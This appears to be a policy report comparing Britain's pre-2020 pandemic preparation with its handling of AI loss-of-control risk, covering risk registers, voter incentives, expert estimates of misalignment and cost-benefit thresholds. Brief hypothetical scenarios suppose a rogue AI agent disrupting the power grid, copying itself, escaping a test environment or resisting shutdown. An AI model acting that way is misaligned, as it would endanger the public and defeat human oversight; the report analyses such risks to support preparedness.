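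The table compares documents with different purposes, and a blank cell does not prove that nobody in government has done the work. The classified assessment behind the register may contain more. But hospitals, councils and companies would have to cope with an emergency, and they plan largely from what the government shows them. It has shown them little they could use to plan for a loss of control over AI.

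### What follows from calling AI chronic

The UK government has a reasonable case for calling AI a chronic risk. Job losses, biased decisions and disinformation build up over years, and no emergency service can respond to them. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* argues that such risks are too systemic and long-lasting for assessments based on probability to work well. Jarvis made the related point that the register exists to inform emergency preparedness and should contain the scenarios most useful for that. Experts cannot agree on the likelihood, nature or timing of a loss-of-control incident, so any score would rest on thin evidence. Officials can also point out that the country prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, whatever their cause. The label doesn't mean the risk is unimportant, since climate change is on the same list.

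Emergency planning relies on acute entries. Local planners use the scenarios in these entries to decide what to rehearse, and ministers use the scores to compare emergencies. A chronic risk reaches emergency planners only through the acute entry for another risk.

This indirect route works for misuse, because cyberattacks and biological attacks already have entries and owners, but it works badly for an emergency that starts with an AI system. If an AI agent, acting on its own, disrupted the electricity network, the plan for a national power cut would help hospitals keep running. It would probably not cover how to find copies of the agent, or who could order a computing company to switch them off. On that last point, Whittaker reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank behind *Future Proof*, has argued that the government lacks the powers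 it would need to intervene in a crisis.

The government's words also fit the acute definition better than the chronic one. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle, which is hard to read as a description of gradual erosion.

Officials could divide AI into several risks, as they already do with infectious disease. They treat antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk and a pandemic as an acute one, though resistance makes some outbreaks worse. AI could keep its chronic entry for jobs and disinformation and gain one or two acute entries for particular emergencies. The Cabinet Office accepted as early as 2023 that AI had implications for both kinds of risk, so this change would largely fit its existing position.

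There is some evidence that the acute method can work for AI. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes how researchers in Australia applied the British method to five national-scale AI threats, including unreliable AI agents, and asked 64 specialists to assess them. The researchers concluded that general-purpose AI posed risks to national security and that existing safeguards were inadequate. This was a research project, not a government register, and its results depend heavily on whom the researchers asked. Still, it weakens the argument that nobody could score such risks. The British method also lets officials attach a low confidence rating to a score, which seems better than giving no score when evidence is thin.

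In PoliticsHome, a British parliamentarian promoting a bill on superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at all mental tasks) cites a coalition of more than 125 members who regard it as a national security threat. Recognising it as one might get ministers' attention, but would not by itself produce a scenario or a plan. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The first is that the government has not defined which harms are acceptable or set thresholds for risk. Without these, planners can't tell how bad an AI scenario has to be to justify spending money on it.

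An acute-risk entry for AI could also do harm if officials got it wrong. The pre-2020 entry for new diseases other than influenza was complete, but anyone who relied on its figure of 200 deaths was worse prepared than someone who had been told that the scale was unknown. An AI entry that covered only a brief, contained malfunction could mislead planners in the same way, so officials would do better to include at least one scenario in which the first attempt to regain control fails.

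## Which causes of the pandemic failure carry over to AI

If ministers neglected a pandemic for reasons that also apply to AI, improving the AI entry in the risk register would not be enough to make them prepare for it. In April 2020, Chris Tyler's *Governments knew a pandemic was a threat* suggested six reasons why governments had done so little about the warnings in their own registers. Comparable events were beyond living memory, and earlier alarms had bred distrust. Elections came too often, and nobody got credit for preventing a harm. The registers were confusing, and publishing a risk was politically dangerous for a government that had not prepared for it. Tyler did not test these explanations, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

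### Memory and false alarms

Tyler thought some Western policymakers did not believe a pandemic could be so bad. The 1918 influenza was too long ago to remember, SARS and swine influenza had done little damage in the West, and health workers had contained Ebola fairly easily outside West Africa. Many people also assumed modern medicine could cope with any pandemic.

The main evidence for this explanation is that places with recent experience did better. The Independent links the early success of Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea partly to what they had learned from SARS. But memory cannot be the whole explanation. *Pandemic apathy* points out that serious pandemic prevention programmes repeatedly failed in the US Congress even after COVID-19. It suggests that people may have been sick of the subject, and that improving ventilation may be less exciting than hunting terrorists.

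This cause applies to AI more strongly than it did to pandemics, because nobody can remember an AI disaster on that scale. For officials, the faith in modern medicine also has an equivalent in Narayan's assurance that existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents of summer 2026. He may well be right, but Western health officials also had good grounds for confidence, based on the outbreaks they had seen before 2020.

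Distrust after earlier alarms has so far been less of a problem for AI. Tyler reported that some politicians and commentators thought scientists had cried wolf over bird and swine influenza. Governments have not yet paid for a large AI precaution that proved unnecessary, so sceptics have no equivalent of the 1976 vaccination programme to cite. They might get one if a few quiet years follow the warnings of late 2026. Tyler also noticed that pandemics often shared a chart with space weather, which sounds like something from *Star Trek*. AI warnings already face the same difficulty of sounding like science fiction, as the MI5 chief's disclaimer about Hollywood suggests.

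### What voters reward

Two of Tyler's reasons concern elections. Politicians who face voters every few years tend to put off long-term investment, and the public rarely thanks anyone for preventing a problem. Norman Mineta, the US transport secretary, won praise for insisting on bulletproof cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tyler asks how much praise Mineta would have received for doing so beforehand.

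The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined election results, federal spending and disaster damage for 3,141 U.S. counties, excluding Alaska, across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They totaled three years of each county's federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood protection and contingency planning. They then estimated whether the president's party did better where each kind of spending had risen. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county, lasting differences between counties and the national swing in each election.

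Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending won votes. They measured spending as ln(dollars per person + 1), and in their fuller model each unit of relief added 0.454 percentage points to the incumbent party's vote share. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would add 0.454 × ln(11/2), or about 0.77 points. They estimated that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error small enough to rule out an effect nearly as large as that of relief.

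Voters ignored preparedness spending, but Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The $7 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

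Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but their tests count against short electoral cycles as the explanation. Voters gave about as much credit for relief over three years as for relief in the final year before an election. They gave no credit for preparedness, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. A government with longer terms would probably have much the same incentives.

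Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the inference that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% put prevention ahead of relief and 20% chose relief. They also described a hypothetical governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Voters also approved nine of eleven referendums on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022, a slightly higher rate than for comparable referendums on all subjects. Eleven is a small sample, and both the 2021 survey and a 2023 follow-up came after COVID-19 began, although the follow-up gave similar results when the pandemic was less prominent.

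Both sets of findings could be right. The survey respondents knew what the governor had done, but few voters in a real election hear about a new flood barrier. Politicians may also misread the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think their constituents care more about relief than preparedness. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials they are wrong to fear a backlash if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and somebody explains it.

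On this account, preparation goes unrewarded mostly because nobody sees it. Healy and Malhotra found that larger projects won no more votes than small ones, which is some evidence against this account, but they did not measure news coverage. They also mention an exception that fits the account well. After 2001, the US government invested heavily in airport security, which every passenger can see.

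### Tabarrok's review

Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025) describes a 2025 review of the economics of disaster preparation by Tabarrok, the economist who argues that AI makes pandemics more likely. He blames the failures of 2020 on short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame, and doubts that better leaders would have avoided them. Dinerstein explains the fear of blame in *We Were Warned. We Still Failed*. Acting early carries an immediate and obvious political risk, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and is harder to trace to anyone.

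Tabarrok thinks the missing reward matters most when a government avoids a disaster altogether. In *The Prophet’s Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he writes that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards. One critic of his paper called the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer exaggerated. Tabarrok answers that governments had agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible.

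He sees the same incentive in Britain's plan to cope with a pandemic's effects rather than prevent them. That is possible, but the British papers suggest a simpler reason, that health officials thought nothing could stop the virus from spreading.

The American evidence fits his argument better. Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025) quotes his figures for the national stockpile, which held about 35 million N95 masks when health workers and first responders needed an estimated 3.5 billion. Many of the masks were more than ten years old and rotting. Once the pandemic began, some $60 billion went to airline staff, whose employers and unions already knew which members of Congress to approach. The government's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, was new and had no such supporters.

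Tabarrok's remedies are meant to work without political courage. He would create a pandemic trust fund of $250 billion in government bonds, with the legal authority to spend it granted in advance. At 3% interest, the fund would also yield $7.5 billion a year for routine work. He is sceptical of the usual call for a single powerful authority, because the United States created the Department of Homeland Security for that purpose after 2001 and was still unprepared in 2020. He prefers temporary bodies such as the British Vaccine Taskforce. These can respond quickly, but a body created after an emergency begins cannot prepare for it, which weakens his argument against permanent posts such as a chief risk officer.

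The lack of reward for prevention carries over to AI almost unchanged. A plan for finding and shutting down a rogue AI agent would protect everyone a little, but nobody would profit from it directly. If a minister persuaded a company to hold back a dangerous system, critics could say the system would have been harmless, and the minister could not easily prove otherwise.

Short electoral cycles discourage preparation for AI less than they did for a pandemic. A British government in 2018 faced roughly a one-in-seven chance of a pandemic within five years, so most ministers could expect to leave office first. Ministers now say serious trouble from AI is close, and a politician who believes that has a selfish reason to prepare.

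### Registers, secrecy and groupthink

Tyler complained that registers overwhelm readers with long lists and scatter graphs, and that their apparent precision can make people feel safer than they are. The Covid-19 Inquiry similarly found that British policy documents were outdated, full of jargon and too complex, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts. Hallett asked for a "radical simplification" of the whole system for civil emergencies.

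Theresa May had understood that pandemic influenza was the country's greatest risk, so confusion at the top of government was probably not the main problem. The falsely precise estimate of 200 deaths from any other new disease did more damage. There is no such figure for AI, and a reader has to piece the risk together from three documents, one of which the government has not published. Simpler wording would not help much unless somebody also wrote a scenario.

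Secrecy is harder to assess. Tyler suggested that some governments keep their risk registers private because publishing a risk puts pressure on them to act, and he gave New Zealand as an example. Even after COVID-19 struck, Tony Lynch, a senior national security official there, refused a March 2022 request for the register's pandemic entry and released it only after discussions with the Ombudsman. New Zealand has since become more open, and its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet now describes a register of 28 national risks on its website.

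The link between secrecy and poor preparation is weak, however. Britain published its register from 2008 and still prepared badly. Fear of embarrassment could explain why Jarvis did not say whether the next register would cover loss of control of AI, but so could security concerns or unfinished work.

There is better evidence for groupthink among advisers. Hallett found it in Britain, and Matt Boyd describes an example from New Zealand on a University of Otago blog. From 2017 he and a colleague modelled when closing the border in a pandemic might make economic sense. When they asked the Ministry of Health for research money, officials said they could not fund the work because closure would never be a policy option. New Zealand closed its border in 2020, and Boyd counts this among its most effective measures. He is defending his own research, but his account shows how a shared assumption can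 stop people from studying an alternative.

AI has no comparable orthodoxy, because experts disagree openly about whether and when people might lose control of it. The danger is relying on advice from too narrow a group. The government testers and company heads whom Burnham consulted may share blind spots. The officials who mapped Britain's chronic risks seem to have overlooked accidents that begin with an AI system, as their predecessors overlooked large outbreaks of anything except influenza.

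### The 2020 debate among AI safety researchers

In the first months of the pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), which questioned the hope that society would have time to adjust if advanced AI arrived gradually. She used Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than past economic growth.

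A slow takeoff should let institutions learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered these advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. They did not adapt the lessons of SARS to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were still comparing the disease to influenza. Krakovna, who called her argument "fairly speculative", thought that people might likewise dismiss the risks of advanced AI until it was too late.

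Krakovna's point about agreement now looks too pessimistic, at least for Britain, where the prime minister warned of a tipping point in November 2026. Her doubts about learning and warning signs have held up better, since the *Chronic Risks Analysis* left out loss of control even after the Bletchley Declaration. She later saw some reason for hope, because she believed governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. This suggested that institutions improve with practice, at least on familiar kinds of warning.

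Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that AI would bring fewer surprises close to the decisive moment than COVID-19, which caused problems that recent epidemics had not, such as a worldwide shortage of masks. He expected the underlying causes of AI failures to change little as systems grew more powerful, so researchers would have met most of them in weaker systems first. Another participant objected that governments had also failed at familiar problems in 2020, and Shah conceded that this weakened his point. The incidents of 2026 support both of them. If existing security practice would have prevented the incidents, their causes were not very new, as Shah expected, but familiarity with the causes was not enough to prevent them.

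Shah also expected institutions to have more time to act on AI. He estimated that most had taken about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if those decisions stretched over years. Three years did pass between the Bletchley Declaration and Burnham's warning. But British officials had more than eight years to update their 2011 pandemic strategy and never did. Extra time helps only if something makes officials use it, and Shah doubted that AI would produce the kind of crisis that speeds up decisions.

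Shah's best argument was that people can prevent dangerous AI, whereas they can mostly only limit the damage from a pandemic. Nobody has to release a system whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Krakovna answered that people can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah agreed, but thought no current technology could eliminate pandemics. This difference gives governments an option with AI that they largely lacked with influenza, but Tabarrok expects politicians to get the least credit for prevention.

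Others in the debate thought the pandemic looked more like a sudden AI transition. They argued that a virus nobody had heard of in early December 2019 had shut down much of the world by April, whereas gradual progress in AI would be as obvious as cars are. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* makes a similar point, that in a slow takeoff AI would transform much of the economy well before it surpassed people. AI was conspicuous by late 2026, but world output had not doubled on either of Christiano's timescales, so his test was still inconclusive.

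Krakovna's reply to this objection is persuasive. She compared the 2020 emergency response to an AI transition lasting months, and the poor preparation before it to a slow transition. Someone judging an AI entry in a risk register should therefore look mainly at the years before 2020, when governments had time to prepare and did not use it well.

### Sorting the causes

The causes differ both in how much they mattered before 2020 and in how far they apply to AI.

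| Proposed cause | Evidence that it mattered for pandemics | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for harm averted | Good for natural disasters, indirect for pandemics | Carries over |
| No comparable event in memory | Moderate | Carries over, more strongly |
| Groupthink among advisers | Good in the UK | Carries over weakly |
| Confusing registers | Weak for ministers, better for planners | Carries over weakly, as missing content |
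| Danger of publishing a risk | Weak | Carries over weakly |
| Distrust after earlier alarms | Moderate | Carries over weakly so far |
| Short electoral cycles | Weak | Carries over weakly |
| Public thought not to know or care | Mixed | Reverses for now |

The last row comes from Tyler's remark that politicians believed the public either did not know about such risks or did not care. Few politicians could have believed that about AI in late 2026. But pandemics had also received plenty of publicity, and it did not get the masks replaced. Conversable Economist lists prominent stories in *Time* and on CNN, a Bill Gates talk that millions watched, and the 2011 film *Contagion*.

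Attention to AI has come with real incidents, which is an advantage because incidents seem to move voters more than forecasts do. In January 2005, experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Healy and Malhotra recount that large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, although many of them lived nowhere near the levees.

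That willingness may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but the fall is too large for that to explain all of it. If interest in AI fades as quickly, voters may readily support spending on it for only a year or two.

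Attention also favours visible measures. Healy and Malhotra suspect that the United States spent too much on airline security after 2001 for this reason. A cabinet committee on AI makes the news when the prime minister announces it, but a rehearsal of switching off a data centre probably would not.

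## Estimating likelihood without a historical record

British officials could give a pandemic a likelihood score because epidemics have happened often enough to estimate their frequency. Nobody has a comparable record for loss of control over AI, which makes it easier to leave that danger without a score.

### From past outbreaks to an annual probability

The simplest method is to count past pandemics, as Matt Hancock's officials did to estimate a 3% chance of an influenza pandemic each year. But the three pandemics of the twentieth century are too few to show how bad the next one might be. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used a much longer record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and modern treatments changed how later epidemics ended. For the 182 epidemics with both a death toll and a duration,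 they calculated intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population.

They then fitted a curve that gives the chance of an epidemic exceeding a given intensity. Among the larger epidemics, one ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. By this curve, roughly 1 epidemic in 38 reaches the intensity of COVID-19, and 1 in 285 reaches that of the 1918 influenza.

The last step is to account for how often epidemics begin, since a year with several new ones has more chances of an extreme one. Using the rate of new epidemics in 2000–2019, Marani and colleagues estimated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once in 129 years, with a 95% range of 120–140 years. That is a 0.8% chance each year, or nearly 4% over five years. For an epidemic like that of 1918, they estimated once in 879 years, with a range of 730–1,081.

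These are the corrected figures. Marani and colleagues originally gave 59 years for COVID-19, with a range of 55–64, and 400 years for 1918, but a correction in March 2023 more than doubled both. The old and new ranges do not overlap. The team had produced the ranges by randomly varying the historical figures by up to 50%, which allows for poor records but not for an error elsewhere in the analysis.

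Other researchers think the historical record is a poor guide, however carefully it is analysed. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023), Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues point out that severe epidemics are few, that old records miss many deaths, and that conditions have changed. Air travel, for example, now spreads an infection before anyone detects it. They used computer simulations of outbreaks instead, and estimated the chance of a pandemic with COVID-19's death toll at 2–3% a year. Over five years that is 10–14%, which is within the British register's 5–25% band, whereas the estimate from historical records falls in the band below.

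So even for a hazard with centuries of records, two careful teams' estimates differ by a factor of about three. It would be unreasonable to expect an estimate about AI to be more precise.

### Why counting fails for some AI risks and not others

Counting past events works if there are enough comparable ones and the process that produced them has not changed much. Neither condition holds for loss of control. Companies have sold capable general-purpose AI models for about four years without a catastrophe. But even if the chance of a catastrophe were 53% every year, there would still be a 1-in-20 chance of four years without one, so the record so far rules out very little. The chance is also unlikely to stay the same, because each generation of models can do things that the previous one could not.

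The likelihood of AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks is easier to estimate, because criminals committed both long before they had AI, and banks, insurers and police have records of them. An analyst can start from the existing rate and estimate how much AI changes it. Suppose, for illustration, that an industry suffers a serious attack once every twenty years and that AI doubles the rate. The annual chance rises from about 5% to about 10%. The analyst has to guess only the doubling, and can check it against new reports within a few years.

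Crime records are also a weak guide to an attack that disables several essential services at once, because many victims never report a crime and most recorded crimes are small. But the Cabinet Office's method for malicious attacks does not depend on counts alone, since it also considers the attackers' intent. An AI system that escapes control by accident, though, has no human attacker whose intent analysts could study.

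Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They note that cybercrime has precedents that can partly anchor an estimate, while misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals or values) has no historical base rate. Their study is the most detailed recent attempt to quantify such risks despite the lack of a base rate.

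### The 2026 expert study

The study used expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities when records are missing. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with eminent colleagues, and the repeated rounds expose misunderstandings about the question.

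*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. According to the paper's supplement, 45% of those who gave their type of employer worked at universities, 5% in government and 4%, or nine people, at companies developing frontier AI. About 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America.

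The study covered 24 types of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming governments and organisations would carry on as before, and once assuming those bodies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risk.

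The definition of catastrophe matters a great deal here. The scale described it in ten areas of harm, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state. These are not obviously equivalent, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and experts may have had different ones in mind. The financial threshold is also fairly low. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated that influenza pandemics cost the world an average of about $500 billion a year, counting the value of lives lost. An AI harm could therefore count as catastrophic at a fifth of that yearly average. (The threshold had been lower still. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some existing harms already cost more than that each year.)

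On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. The table shows seven of the risks, with 95% ranges where Saeri and colleagues give them in their main results. The first figure for environmental harm and the second for false information come from the trade news site PPC Land.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
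|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

Pragmatic measures lowered the expected severity of every risk, but each risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: the first four in the table, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, fell by about half.

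It's hard to tell what the experts thought would produce these reductions, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the measures short. One expert may have imagined a treaty and another better testing. The risks with the highest initial estimates also tended to fall the most. Experts may have thought those risks were easier to reduce, but a high estimate has more room to fall.

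The 18 figures also cannot be combined into a single probability of disaster. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but they overlap. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

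### Whether the panel was bound to be worried

A sceptic can object that people who work on AI risk will say that AI is risky, and the way the team recruited the panel partly supports this objection. Anyone could nominate themselves. In the two recruitment channels where the team could track responses, 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey, and those who were more worried may have been more willing to take part. Each expert also rated their own specialism, and people may be inclined to think their own specialism especially dangerous.

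Saeri and colleagues accept most of this. They also cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters are generalists with strong records of predicting events. Saeri and colleagues reply that generalists lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks, and that the panel's figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. They present the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as measured frequencies.

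This reply supports the ranking of the risks better than their size. A tenfold error would turn 10% into 1%, which would lower the likelihood score in the British register from 4 to the border between 2 and 3. The ranking has some independent support, because all the experts, whatever their specialism, also chose their top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and concentration of power second, with 24%. Both were also near the top for severity. The match is far from perfect, though, since overreliance on AI was eighth among the concerns but twentieth for severity.

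Repeated rounds can correct a misunderstanding but are unlikely to correct a belief that the whole panel shared at the start. British pandemic advisers had the same weakness when they agreed too readily about influenza. A better panel would include people who doubt the danger and would report their answers separately. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence (RSK0063)* that their research centre at Cambridge seeks out varied experts for such exercises and uses a "red team" to widen the range of scenarios.

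### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments choose and reward people for accuracy instead of expertise. Participants forecast many events, and organisers score the forecasts that can be checked soon. This gives some protection against the bias of a panel of worried specialists, but people who forecast next year's events well may not be as good at forecasting catastrophes that have never happened.

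The results vary widely too. According to Saeri and colleagues, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century. Tournament estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, a 35-fold difference. The Delphi figures are much higher, but the gap doesn't show how far the specialists exaggerated, because the events are very different. One tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi scale required only a million.

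### Smaller incidents, step-by-step models and plausibility

Small incidents happen more often than large ones, so they can be used to estimate the chance of a disaster nobody has seen. Researchers can extend the epidemic curve this way because many small outbreaks and a few large ones lie on the same line. Someone might draw a similar line for AI-assisted fraud, from individual losses up to large ones. For loss of control, nobody knows how steep the line is, or whether there is one. An AI agent that gets out of a test environment may have little in common with one that resists being shut down. Incident counts also rise when more people use AI or when reporting improves, even if each system is as safe as before.

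Another approach is to break a disaster into steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six risks, and treats sudden and gradual loss of control separately. Each model runs from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For a biological weapon, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequences are mass injury and death. Chin avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. British officials left accidents that begin with an AI system out of their map of chronic risks, and could use such models to describe these accidents.

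Chin's models describe how harm could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. Giving each step a probability and multiplying would produce an estimate, but small disagreements about the steps can change the result greatly. If a disaster needs four steps and each has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the total is 0.01%. If each has a 30% chance, the total is 0.81%, which is 81 times higher. The estimate will also be too low if the analyst has missed another route to the same disaster. Step-by-step models are probably more useful for finding places to intervene than for producing a likelihood score.

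Officials could also score plausibility instead of probability. They might ask whether researchers have demonstrated each step in a sequence, whether known safeguards would stop it, and whether independent experts find it credible. Avin and colleagues similarly argue that existential risks, which by definition have no precedent in human history, are plausible enough to deserve attention, particularly because any response has to come before the damage is irreversible. Scoring plausibility avoids claiming more knowledge than anyone has, and it fits the register's existing test of a "challenging yet plausible" scenario.

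The drawback is that many scenarios are plausible. A minister choosing between an AI measure and a flood barrier needs some idea of how likely each danger is, which a plausibility score does not provide. The score would work better as a test for deciding which scenarios to examine further. Experts could then give a wide probability range for each scenario that passes.

### When a measure pays for itself

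A government can often make a decision without a precise probability, if it can tell whether the probability is above some threshold. Suppose a measure costs *C* a year and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss *L*. If the loss has an annual probability *p*, the measure saves *p* × *r* × *L* a year on average. It pays for itself if

*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

Suppose a measure costs £100 million a year and cuts the risk of a £300 billion loss, about what COVID-19 cost the UK in 2020, by 10%. It breaks even if the annual probability of that loss is 0.33% (£100 million divided by £30 billion). All the figures in this table are illustrative.

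| Case | *C* | *r* | *L* | Annual threshold | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | £100m | 10% | £300bn | 0.33% | 1.7% |
| Costs twice as much | £200m | 10% | £300bn | 0.67% | 3.3% |
| Costs a tenth as much | £10m | 10% | £300bn | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Removes only 1% of the risk | £100m | 1% | £300bn | 3.3% | 16% |
| Prevents a smaller loss | £100m | 10% | £30bn | 3.3% | 16% |
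| Prevents a larger loss | £100m | 10% | £1,000bn | 0.1% | 0.5% |

A tenfold error in any input changes the threshold tenfold, and *r* is probably the hardest input to estimate. The Delphi panel's averages imply that an unspecified set of measures, at an unspecified cost, would reduce the seven risks listed earlier by about 30–60%. A single £100 million programme would presumably achieve much less. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, so their study does not provide a value of *r* for any particular measure.

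It's also a mistake to take *p* from one kind of event and *L* from another. The Delphi panel's 9% estimate for misalignment, after mitigation, is equivalent to nearly 2% a year, well above the starting threshold. But in that study, a worldwide loss of $100 billion was enough for an event to count as catastrophic. If the UK bore 3% of that, roughly its share of the world economy, it would lose a little over £2 billion, and the threshold would exceed 40% a year.

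The threshold is lower for the much larger disasters in the tournaments, at 0.01% a year for a loss of £10 trillion. The highest tournament estimate for 2030 would be above that threshold and the lowest would be below it, so here the disagreement among forecasters does affect the decision. Passing the test means only that a measure is better than doing nothing, because the same money might prevent more harm elsewhere.

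### A good estimate was not enough

A lack of probabilities does not explain much of the British failure. Madhav and colleagues argue that governments neglect pandemics partly because they lack probabilities for comparing preparation with other spending, and that may be true in many countries. But Hancock's officials gave him an annual probability of 3%, and Fan, Jamison and Summers had published their estimate of pandemic losses before COVID-19. Even if only one pandemic in five were as costly as COVID-19, the annual chance of such a loss would have been 0.6%, nearly twice the threshold in the starting case. The Department of Health still did not revise its 2011 strategy.

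The lack of a base rate is therefore at most one of the obstacles to preparing for AI risks. Even with a reliable probability estimate, ministers would still get little credit for preventing a disaster.

The lack of a historical record does give doubters a stronger argument, though. In 2018 a Treasury official who wanted to refuse money for pandemic preparation had to explain away three pandemics in a century. An official refusing money for AI preparation can fairly say that the best-known figures come from people who already worked on AI risk. The break-even calculation is a partial answer to this objection. To reject the £100 million measure because disaster is too unlikely, the official would have to argue that the chance is below 0.33% a year, and the historical record supports that claim no better than it supports a higher estimate.

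## Deciding who is responsible for the risk

Showing that a measure would pay for itself achieves little unless someone is responsible for carrying it out. For AI, that responsibility is hard to assign, partly because people use "owner" in two senses.

In a risk register, the owner of a risk is whoever must prepare for it, whereas in everyday speech the owner of something dangerous is whoever controls it. For a natural pandemic, the risk owner is a health department, and nobody controls the virus. For frontier AI, several parts of government share the preparation, while a few companies decide which models to train and release. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent, so for most countries all the leading companies are foreign.

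Confusing the two senses makes a government appear to be doing more than it is. A minister who asks a company to be careful has not given hospitals a plan, and giving them one would not stop the company from releasing an unsafe model.

### The lead department for pandemics

Under the British model, a lead department is responsible for its risk from the first scenario through to the emergency, so in principle its minister cannot claim that it was someone else's job.

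The Department of Health was the lead department for pandemics throughout the years when preparation failed, yet it left the actions from Exercise Alice unassigned and never updated its 2011 strategy. It shared the work with many other bodies, in an overall structure that Hallett called "labyrinthine". Public Health England would have run much of the testing and contact tracing, the housing department dealt with local resilience forums, and the devolved governments made their own plans. The Cabinet Office and the Department of Health jointly chaired the board that was supposed to fix the problems found in Exercise Cygnus, but the board went a year without meeting.

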